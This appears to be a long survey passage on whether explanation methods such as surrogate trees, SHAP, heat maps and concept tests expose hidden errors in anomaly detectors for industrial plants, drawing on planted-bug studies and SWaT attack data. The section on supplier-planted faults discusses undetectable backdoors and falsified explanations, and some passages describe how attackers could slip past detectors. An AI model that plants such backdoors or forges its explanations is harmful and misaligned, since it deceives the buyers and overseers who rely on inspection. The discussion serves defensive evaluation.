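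A surrogate can also agree with the model for the wrong reason. In the tank's records, the valve is open exactly when the inflow is 2 litres a second, so a tree that splits on the valve position will agree perfectly with a detector that uses only the inflow. High agreement on the training data means only that the tree gives the same answers, which is weaker than faithfulness. It leaves the engineer with the same ambiguity as the test scores. Jacobs and colleagues suggest removing the most important input, retraining the model and extracting a new tree. This helps find shortcuts in the data, but retraining produces a different model from the one in service.

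Surrogate trees are best at showing errors in training, since a shortcut that decides most cases will appear near the top of the tree. They can hint at an error in configuration if a sensor that should matter is missing from the tree. They reveal little about architecture, because a tree describes only the model's outputs.

### What 99% agreement leaves out

At 99% agreement, 1 case in 100 is unexplained, or about 86 of the 8,640 assessments the tank's detector makes each day. That might be acceptable if the unexplained cases were a random selection, but they tend to be the unusual ones.

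The percentage of readings on which the tree and the detector agree means very little when alarms are rare. If the detector raises an alarm at one reading in a thousand, a tree with no branches that always outputs "no alarm" agrees with it 99.9% of the time. The F1 score is a better measure, since this tree would score 0, but it can also be falsely reassuring.

Suppose engineers test a tree on 8,640 cases, of which 240 are simulated freezes of the level sensor, spread evenly over the day. The detector raises an alarm in 230 of them and stays silent in the 10 that fall in the blind hour. The tree has the sensible rule "alarm if the level is constant while the valve is open", so it raises an alarm in all 240. On the 8,400 normal cases both are silent. They disagree in 10 cases out of 8,640, which is an agreement of 99.9%, and the F1 score is

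2 × 230 / (240 + 230) ≈ 0.98

An engineer who read only the tree would conclude that the detector catches frozen sensors at any hour. A former employee of the vendor would use the 10 cases that the tree gets wrong.

Pruning makes this more likely. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the rare branches often reflect quirks of the training data and that people can ignore them when trying to understand a model's most important decisions. That is reasonable for judging what a model mostly does, but pruning discards branches that matter for security, because an attacker has no reason to stick to common cases. A user can ask for more branches, but must then run Trustee again and will usually get a different tree, because Trustee samples randomly.

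With little effort, engineers can examine the cases where the tree and the model disagree, as well as the tree itself. All 10 disagreements occur between two and three in the morning, which is a stronger clue than anything in the tree's rules. Engineers can also report agreement separately for alarms, each operating mode and simulated faults, instead of giving one figure. Neither remedy works if the test cases contain no frozen sensor at night, and the surrogate would not show that those cases were missing.

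### Grouping attributions

Another way to get from single outputs to a general pattern is to compute thousands of attributions and sort them. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method for images, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Researchers call a model's reliance on a shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner.

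SpRAy first makes an attribution map for every image, giving each pixel a score. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the model and divides it among the inputs at each layer. SpRAy then shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between pairs of maps. The clustering also produces eigenvalues, and a large gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues indicates that the groups are clearly separate. People then look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

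The best-known result concerns an image classifier that was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and recognised horses about as well as the best models of the time. SpRAy found that the classifier used four strategies. In some images it relied on the horse and rider, and in others on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the remaining two groups, one of upright and one of wide photographs, it relied on a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

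This case is weaker evidence for grouping than its fame suggests, because inspection of individual maps had already revealed the tag. A less well-known result in the same work is more persuasive. A neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had adapted to the same photographs accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of the others. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding usually extended a plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. People had looked through maps for all 20 classes of object without noticing this. SpRAy put the padded aeroplanes in their own group, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

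Grouping windows by their feature weights can reveal a pattern that averaging the weights would hide. Suppose a plant's detector gives the time of day 90% of the weight in 2% of windows and none in the rest. The time of day would rank low, with an average weight of 1.8%, but the affected windows would form a conspicuous group. To find missed alarms, engineers would have to include windows in which the detector raised no alarm.

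The method is suited to finding training errors, especially shortcuts that apply to only part of the data. It can also catch mistakes in how the software prepares the data, as the padding shows. An error that affects every case equally is harder to find because no group of attributions stands out.

### A defect detector that relied on fine grain

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found an error of this general sort in industrial inspection. Unsupervised learning means learning from examples without labels, as the tank's detector does when it trains on normal operation. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the team works.

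The experiment used MVTec-AD, a public set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials. The training images show only good products, while the test images include defective ones. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, that compares a new photograph with the stored photographs of good products. It squares the difference at every pixel, adds up the squares and gives the new photograph a high anomaly score if the sum is large even for the most similar good products. The researchers kept the five categories in which the detector worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The average F1 score for defects was 0.92, and the detector missed 4% of the defective items.

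Attributions for single images looked mostly reassuring, since the highest scores fell on the defects. However, a noticeable part of the total score came from the background, and the pixel maps did not show why.

To find out, Kauffmann and colleagues restated the attribution in terms of frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe fine grain, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Their software converts the image into frequencies and back again before it reaches the detector. This leaves the anomaly score unchanged, but it allows the attribution to stop halfway and divide the score among the frequencies. With only two pixels, whose differences from the stored image are a and b, the division is

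a² + b² = (a + b)² / 2 + (a − b)² / 2

The first term on the right is the coarse difference and the second is the fine difference. If a = 3 and b = 1, the score of 10 consists of 8 coarse points and 2 fine points. If a = 2 and b = −2, the score is 8 and all of it is fine. A pixel map of this second case would show 4 points on each pixel without showing that they come from grain.

Averaged over the defective test images, the breakdown by frequency showed that much of the anomaly score came from fine detail unrelated to the defects, such as specks on the pills, stripes in the wood and individual toothbrush bristles. The defects themselves appeared mostly in the middle frequencies, so the detector was giving right answers partly because of this unrelated detail.

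Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how the software shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The original method kept some pixels and dropped the others, which left the picture grainy. They replaced it with one that includes antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels. A factory could make the same change by updating its image software. The pictures improved, but the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

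A made-up example shows why cleaner photographs hide defects. Suppose grain adds 50 points to every photograph's score, a defect adds 20, and the alarm threshold is 60. Good products score 50 and defective ones 70. After the update, only the stored photographs are grainy, so grain adds 25 points instead of 50. Good products now score 25 and defective ones 45, so every defective product passes.

The repair was a filter that blurs each photograph slightly before it reaches the detector, in training as well as in use, to remove the fine grain. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the same change on PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares small patches of an image using features from a neural network.

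| Detector | F1, original resizing | F1, antialiased resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The averages hide large differences between products. D2Neighbors' score fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood but hardly changed on pills. PatchCore did worst on toothbrushes, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.64, possibly because the smoothing made the thin, bent bristles that mark a defect fainter.

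This hidden error is mainly one of architecture. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute it more to the design of the detectors, which do not filter out irrelevant grain, than to the data. More photographs of good toothbrushes would not have helped. The resizing method is part of the configuration, and changing it revealed the error.

The case is good evidence that explanations can lead engineers to an error that an acceptance test misses, but the software change was simulated and no factory was involved. Somebody who happened to test a second resizing method would have found the drop without any explanation, and a factory that readjusted its threshold after the update might have recovered part of the loss. The explanation gave the researchers a reason to try this particular change, but only after they had thought to look at frequencies. It also pointed directly to the repair, which a falling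 test score would not have done.

An attacker with access to the camera's software could exploit this error by smoothing the images to let defective parts through. An operator looking at the screen would notice only that the pictures looked better.

PatchCore's losses and an earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), suggest that the problem is not limited to D2Neighbors, which is a simple detector. The study compared explanations with marked defects and found that every detector it examined sometimes relied on the wrong features, each in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the effect.

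Kauffmann and colleagues also examined foundation models, large networks that developers reuse as the basis for many applications. A classifier built on one such network, PubMedCLIP, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, but in the more varied of its two data sources it wrongly reported the disease in 40% of the X-rays labelled COVID-negative. An extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores pairs of regions in two images, showed that the network treated X-rays as similar because both carried written annotations. Engineers could have found the 40% error rate by scoring the two sources separately, but they would have needed to know where each image came from. The explanation did not require that information. PatchCore also takes its features from a network that someone else trained, so a similar error could reach many factories through different products.

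### Testing the inside of a network for a concept

In the remaining procedure, engineers examine the calculations between a network's input and output. They choose a concept that people understand but that is not an input, and test whether the network represents it internally. Fresz and colleagues give the example of tyres in a model that recognises vehicles. For the tank's detector, the concept might be "a technician is cleaning the level sensor".

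The engineers collect windows of data recorded during cleaning and others recorded during ordinary operation. They run both sets through the network and record one layer's activations, the numbers it produces. If a linear model can use these numbers to tell the two sets apart, and can also classify new windows, the layer contains information about cleaning.

Whether the network uses that information is a separate matter. Let v be the direction in which the activations h change from ordinary operation to cleaning, and let g be the calculation that turns the activations into the alarm score. A small step in that direction changes the score at the rate

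∇g(h) · v

Suppose the layer has two neurons, with average activations of (1, 1) in ordinary operation and (3, 1) during cleaning, so that v = (2, 0). If the later layers compute the score from the second neuron alone, the result is 0, and the information about cleaning has no effect on the score. If they subtract 5 points for each unit of the first neuron's activation, the result is −10. The detector then lowers its alarm score when a window resembles cleaning, so an engineer should check what else might produce similar activations, such as a frozen sensor.

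Removing part of a network gives more direct evidence. A classifier built on CLIP, the general image network behind PubMedCLIP, sorted photographs of trucks into eight types with 85.0% accuracy. Explanations showed that it relied on a text logo common in pictures of garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues put such a logo on every photograph, accuracy fell to 80.5%. After they removed the five feature maps (groups of neurons) in an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% on the original photographs and 85.0% on those with the logo. Removing 20 maps reduced both figures to 81.2%, presumably because this also removed useful information.

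Concept tests can show training errors, such as an unwanted association with cleaning. They can also point to an architecture error if no layer contains something the task requires, such as whether the valve position contradicts the level's movement. They are a roundabout way to find configuration errors, since a wrong unit is easier to see in a plot.

Their main drawback is that somebody has to name the concept first, as with stress tests. The examples can also mislead. If technicians always cleaned the sensor between two and three, the direction v might stand for the hour rather than the cleaning. Fresz and colleagues add that suitable concepts are often hard to find, and the methods take a lot of work and usually fit only one type of model.

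Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Most plant data are time series, which Fresz and colleagues list among the areas that research on explanations has neglected. Kauffmann and colleagues expect their analysis to extend fairly easily to other data, and the technique of explaining a model by frequencies came from work on time series. That technique should suit vibration data from bearings, which engineers already analyze by frequency. Concepts will be harder to transfer, because a slow disturbance across ten sensors may have no name, whereas anyone can label a photograph that contains a logo.

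## When an explanation reveals an error

Explanations have revealed real errors, such as models' reliance on the fine grain in product photographs and the padded borders of aeroplane pictures. But researchers rarely publish inspections that found nothing, so published successes are a poor guide to how often inspection works. Controlled tests are a better guide. Researchers put a known error into a model and check whether explanations reveal it, or whether people who read the explanations find it.

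### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it is to its reader. The pump model predicts a start at six o'clock whatever the water level, so "the pump starts because the tank is low" is a plausible explanation of its output but not a faithful one. An engineer might well dismiss the faithful explanation, "the pump starts because it is six o'clock", as a fault in the explanation software.

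An explanation that reveals an error has to look wrong to somebody, because it describes a model doing something it should not do. An engineer who rejects the explanation for looking wrong discards evidence of the error. A plant that chooses its explanation method by how sensible the results look will therefore tend to choose one that hides errors.

Fresz and colleagues list agreement with the model as one property an explanation method should have, but note that LIME and SHAP cannot guarantee it because they work from samples. The *SoK* on security analytics applied nine explanation methods to models for log analysis, malware and manipulated images, and the results varied widely as to which inputs were relevant. Some of that disagreement may come from different baselines, but an engineer who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether it does.

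A bad explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw uninformative explanations did worse than those who saw no explanations.

### Four conditions for finding an error

An engineer who relies on an explanation to find an error will succeed only if four conditions hold:

1. The explanation is faithful.
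2. The error can be expressed in the explanation's terms.
3. The cases examined include some in which the error acts.
4. The engineer knows what ought to matter.

The vendor of the tank's detector might supply an unfaithful explanation, produced by a program that only names the reading furthest from its usual range. The detector almost ignores the inflow because of the wrong unit in its settings. When the inlet valve sticks halfway, the inflow is the most abnormal reading, so the program names it. This is useful to an operator, but an engineer concludes that the detector is monitoring the inflow, and the wrong unit stays in the settings.

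Even a faithful explanation may not reveal an error that cannot be expressed in the features it scores. The tank's detector misses slow leaks because its window covers one minute, while filling the tank takes five minutes, or ten with a leak. An attribution divides the score among the six readings in the window, so it cannot show that the detector needed sixty. Similarly, researchers could not see that the inspection detector relied on fine grain until they scored frequencies instead of pixels.

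Engineers can easily choose the wrong cases to explain because they usually take them from existing records. Fresz and colleagues mention that a change in a factory's lighting can stop a camera system from inspecting products properly. An engineer who studies explanations only for photographs taken under the old lighting has not examined any case in which that error occurs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often share the training data's shortcuts. Explanations computed on such test data therefore leave out the same cases as the test score.

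Suppose a model that predicts bearing wear relies on a 50 Hz component of the vibration signal, because a technician happened to record all the worn bearings with a badly shielded cable that picked up mains hum. A faithful plot clearly shows the reliance on 50 Hz. An electrician would recognise the mains frequency at once, but a data analyst could mistake it for a sign of wear.

If each of the four conditions held in 80% of searches, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41% of searches (0.8⁴).

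### Explanations of a network that has learned nothing

A simple check of faithfulness is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its explanations change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with heat maps, which are attributions drawn over an image. They replaced the learned parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than guess on new images.

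The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as it should, and so did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that a network's last image-processing layer responds to. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. It still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

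Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from integrated gradients no longer correlated with the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible even after many layers had been randomised. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so the shape of the input remains visible whatever the network computes. Plant data could produce the same effect, since a sensor far from its baseline can receive a large score even from a detector that has learned nothing about it.

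Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks outlines and uses no learned model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. The edge detector corresponds to the program that picks out the most abnormal reading at the tank.

These tests can rule out an explanation method, but passing them shows only that the method depends on the network in some way, not that it would reveal a particular mistake. A randomised network is also not an example of a hidden error, because it performs no better than chance and any acceptance test would reject it.

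### Planted bugs of several kinds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied more realistic mistakes by planting four kinds of bug in image classifiers: a shortcut, wrong labels, accidentally reset parameters and inputs unlike the training data.

To create a shortcut, researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network they trained on these pictures then sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had certainly learned the backgrounds. They compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gives all the weight to the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78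 on a more lenient comparison, but high scores are less surprising there because the ideal map is adjusted to each method's own output for the bare background.

The other bugs were harder to see. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the heat map for a mislabelled picture was very similar to the one from a network trained with the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). The heat maps from several methods related to guided backpropagation again did not change when the upper layers held random numbers. For pictures of clothing, networks trained on quite different images sometimes gave heat maps that looked like those of the correctly trained network, although the pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

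A study with 54 people then tested whether the heat maps helped. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. They rejected the models with wrong labels or reset parameters, but mostly because they saw wrong predictions. For the model with the shortcut, most said that the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, the model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods in the study, and some participants recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a task they know nothing about, because they could not recognize errors as easily as they can with dog breeds.

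### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, but an engineer at a plant usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and tied one class in the training data to an artificial signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure stayed below 10% for every signal.

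On images with the tag, the defective models' heat maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map with all its weight on the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for three methods and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. The sound models' heat maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the defective model and 0.76 on the sound one, so an engineer relying on those maps would have been slightly more likely to judge the sound model defective.

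A heat map cannot highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. For three of the methods, the maps from sound and defective models did differ, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer who has only the defective model cannot make this comparison. All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, probably because a heat map can mark a region without showing what about it matters. Concept tests gave no false alarms and revealed the tag and the stripes if someone named them in advance, but they missed the blur even when someone named it.

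For the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
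|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the model that relied on a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the shortcut is unknown, which is a little harsher than their table supports. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4. A rating of 3 is not a rejection, but an engineer in a plant who has doubts can order another test, which the participants could not do.

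The three studies cover very little of what can go wrong with a model in a plant:

| Study | Architecture errors | Configuration errors | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | None | Shuffled labels, which any test score would expose |
| 2020 | None | Reset parameters and unsuitable inputs come closest | Shortcut, wrong labels |
| 2022 | None | None | Three shortcuts |

None of the three studies planted an architecture error, a wrong threshold or a wrong unit. All three used images, and the 2022 study leaves open whether its findings hold for time series, the kind of data most industrial plants have.

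### What one score cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that part of the problem is mathematical, so the particular methods or images may not fully explain the poor experimental results. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

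Three models of the tank illustrate the problem. Each computes an output from the inflow q alone. The inflow is 2 litres a second and the baseline is 0. Because there is only one input, completeness means the inflow's score must be f(2) − f(0).

| How the output depends on the inflow | Score | Effect of a small change at q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2.5 per litre throughout | 5 | Changes the output |
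| Rises to 5 at q = 1, then stays there | 5 | None |
| Rises to 5 at q = 1, then falls by 5 per litre | 0 | Changes the output strongly |

Two models have the same score, although only one responds to the inflow at its present value. The model that responds most has a score of zero, so an engineer would be wrong to take zero to mean "the detector does not use this input".

The general theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the engineer is asking about, as zero does here. The model must also come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, and neural networks of reasonable size do. Suppose an engineer uses the attribution, and nothing else, to decide whether a model responds to an input. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that responds, and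 specificity is the probability of clearing one that does not, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If an engineer wants a guaranteed 90% chance of flagging a model that relies on the clock, some model that ignores the clock will have at most a 10% chance of being cleared. A coin toss reaches the limit of this trade-off, with a 50% chance of flagging a model that relies on the clock and a 50% chance of clearing one that ignores it.

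This statement covers the worst case, and the methods could do better on models produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

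The theorems do not cover methods that lack the two properties, and the plain gradient answers the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. The theorems also do not apply to linear models, which every method describes correctly, and they do not rule out testing the model directly by changing the input many times and watching the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes to have more than a 90% chance of noticing that a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by over 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. Ten inputs that move together require roughly 20,000 runs, while their formula for a single input gives five. Varying SWaT's 51 signals one at a time, in one state of the plant, would therefore take about 255 runs, but trying all combinations would take far too many to be feasible. Like a partial dependence plot, varying one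 signal at a time reveals the blind hour only from a window in which the level is already frozen.

### Replies and later tests

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to the 2022 study, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a common measure for all types of explanation, based on how much the explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut. This measure shows whether the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not whether a person with only one model would notice it. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also planted a known background shortcut, and found that a squared and smoothed version of integrated gradients was the most promising of the methods it tested for exposing it. The choice of method therefore matters, at least if the engineer already suspects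 the background.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, collect the stretches of sound that recur in a classifier's explanations and give them to people to check. They controlled which spurious correlations the training data contained, and report that the procedure reliably uncovered the shortcuts the models had learned, such as predicting applause from laughter. This is encouraging because sound, like plant data, is a time series, and because nobody has to name the concept beforehand. But few people could name a recurring pattern across ten pressure sensors as easily as they recognise laughter.

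*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) notes that models that base their predictions on named concepts still learn shortcuts, and asks people to mark the concepts a model should not use. The instructions explain spurious concepts with the example of a wolf detector that looks for snow. These participants were therefore warned about shortcuts, which the 2022 study suggests is a large part of finding them.

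*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues were wrong to test a single score. SHAP scores for many values of an input form a curve, which is enough to answer the questions that are unanswerable under the theorems. This argument holds for the three tank models, whose curves look quite different. But it also concedes much of Bilodeau and colleagues' practical point, since drawing a curve means running the model many times. According to *InstaSHAP*, the real weakness of SHAP is in handling inputs that matter only in combination, such as a constant level with an open valve.

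Attributions are even less reliable when sensors are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions if they involve one group of correlated inputs, though scores for whole groups can succeed. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no complete ranking of such inputs can be both faithful and stable. If two inputs have equal effects, retraining reverses their order about half the time. At a correlation of 0.7, a 15% difference between their effects is enough to keep the order stable. At 0.9, one effect must be nearly twice the other, and from 0.95 the order is essentially arbitrary. The tank's valve position and inflow are almost perfectly correlated, so if a waterworks retrains its detector every year, the two could swap places in the ranking even though the detector works just as well as before.

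*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that SHAP can give weight to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones, and that the software's approximations make this problem worse. *Null importance* (2026) explains that the meaning of a zero score depends on which values are substituted for missing inputs.

The older results therefore still hold, but in a narrower range of cases. Nobody has shown that guided backpropagation describes what a network learned. The theorems still rule out treating a single SHAP score as proof that an input does or does not matter. The finding about unknown shortcuts is the least settled, because it comes from tests of a few methods on images, and the work on sound suggests the opposite.

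### Faults planted by a supplier

All these tests imitate honest mistakes, which usually leave traces in ordinary data, as the mains hum does, because nobody tries to hide them. A supplier who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that is absent from the buyer's records. Neither the buyer's explanations nor the acceptance test would then include a case in which the backdoor is triggered.

Nadeem and colleagues note in their *SoK* that the supplier can also falsify the explanations, during the model's training or after deployment. A buyer can avoid a forged display by running independent explanation software, but the supplier may have prepared the model so that even this software gives a misleading answer.

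Better explanation methods will not fully solve this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that whoever trains a model can plant some faults that no one else can detect with any feasible amount of computation. The proof relies on the same sort of cryptographic assumptions as encryption and digital signatures, namely that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. One result applies when inspectors can only run the model, and another, limited to certain restricted types of model, applies even when they can read all its parameters and training data. The theorems do not imply that every planted fault is undetectable, or that any supplier of industrial software has planted an undetectable one.

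A clean inspection lowers a buyer's risk of an honest shortcut but not of an undetectable planted fault. Suppose one model in ten contains an honest shortcut, and an inspection with explanations reveals half of these shortcuts but also wrongly flags one sound model in ten. A model that passes has a chance of 0.05 / 0.86, or about 6%, of containing a shortcut, down from 10% before the inspection. Now suppose instead that one model in ten contains an undetectable planted fault. The inspection flags these models exactly as often as sound ones, so the risk stays at 10% for a model that passes.

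A buyer who relies on explanations alone is therefore trusting the supplier's honesty, whether or not the contract says so. The missing assurance has to come from controlling who trains the model and what data they use, or from an independent safeguard such as the float switch.

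## Locating the cause of an alarm in a plant

The researchers who attacked SWaT and WADI recorded which sensor or actuator they manipulated each time, so anyone can check whether an explanation of an alarm points to the right device. Operators also need to know which device is involved, because a technician can't tell where to start from an alarm that covers 51 signals (sensor readings and actuator positions) without identifying any of them.

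Early results were encouraging. Kravchik and Shabtai, who developed the lightweight neural networks for SWaT, found the attacked signal among the few with the largest prediction errors in eight of ten attacks. Hwang and Lee found it among the top three in both attacks they examined. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) point out that the first study evaluated only ten of the 32 attacks in SWaT's test data. When they repeated the test on a much larger scale, the results were considerably worse.

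### 156 manipulations and five detectors

Fung and colleagues used 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. They counted an attack on several devices as one manipulation per device. In the simulator, they changed one sensor or actuator at a time by two to five standard deviations and recorded how the rest of the process responded.

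Two of the five detectors are statistical and treat each signal separately. AR (autoregression) predicts a signal from its own last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a signal's recent values depart from its normal patterns. The other three are neural networks (CNN, GRU and LSTM) that predict all signals together from the last 50 time steps.

The simplest way to locate a manipulation is to rank the signals by their prediction errors. Fung and colleagues compared this ranking with eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, saliency maps and LEMNA. The saliency map multiplies each input by the gradient of the total squared error. LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security software, replaces LIME's single linear surrogate with a mixture of several linear models.

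To score a method, they introduced a measure called AvgRank. For each of M manipulations, they sort the signals by attribution score and note the place r of the manipulated signal among all d signals:

AvgRank = (1/M) Σₘ rₘ / dₘ

Suppose the manipulated signals in three SWaT attacks rank 1st, 4th and 28th out of 51. Their average rank is 11, so AvgRank is 11/51 ≈ 0.22. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5. A weakness of the measure is that one poor rank, like the 28th here, can outweigh two good ones.

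### Ranking signals by prediction error

These are the results for prediction errors at the moment of the alarm:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated signal ranked first | Ranked in the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 10 (8%) | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 24 (18%) | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 40 (39%) | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 26 (30%) | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 27 (24%) | 66% | 0.171 |

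For the three networks, AvgRank lies between 0.14 and 0.19, which corresponds to places 7 to 10 among SWaT's 51 signals. A technician working down the list would typically check six to nine other devices before reaching the manipulated one. The CNN put the manipulated signal in first place most often, but the GRU had the better average because it ranked the signal far down the list less often. Each row covers only the manipulations that the detector found, so part of the difference between rows may come from which attacks were included.

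AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues attribute this to both methods treating each signal separately. If an intruder sends the controller a falsely low tank level, the controller opens the valve and the inflow rises. A detector that does not model how the three signals are related may flag the valve and the inflow as just as unusual as the level, although both are responding correctly to the reading the controller received.

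The attribution methods did worse at the moment of the alarm, even though they can trace an error in one signal back to a false reading in another. Across the three networks, AvgRank was 0.19 to 0.22 for SHAP, 0.22 to 0.26 for saliency maps and about 0.24 for LEMNA.

Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA had been the best of the eight methods in a preliminary test on artificial data. Fung and colleagues replaced the observed readings in a normal window with the network's own prediction, so the prediction error was zero. They then changed one input by two standard deviations, so that any error came from that input alone. Saliency maps and LEMNA located the changed input better than raw errors did for every network and dataset, and SHAP did so everywhere except on the chemical process. The methods can therefore find a single isolated cause, but in a plant under attack, the controllers react to the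 manipulation and other signals soon change too.

### Too early and too late

One SWaT attack shows why the cause of an alarm can be hard to locate. The attacker raised the reading of a chemical analyser, AIT504, which made the plant shut down its reverse osmosis stage. The GRU's prediction error for the analyser was too small to trigger an alarm. No alarm came until more than 100 seconds later, when the rest of the plant had responded and many signals differed from their predictions.

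An early alarm causes the opposite problem. If the detector reacts five steps after a manipulation begins, 45 of the 50 steps in its window still hold normal data, and the attribution has little to work with. For the CNN, Fung and colleagues report these AvgRank values:

| Time from start of manipulation to alarm | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
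| Under 50 steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 steps or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Early alarms are the larger problem because they make up half the cases and all four methods do worst on them. Late alarms also hurt saliency maps and SHAP, as the spreading disturbance would suggest, but LEMNA still performs adequately and raw errors do best on them. The three rows contain different attacks, and the middle row has only ten, so timing may not explain the whole difference. A plant that tunes its detector to react as fast as possible should still expect poorer explanations in the first minute.

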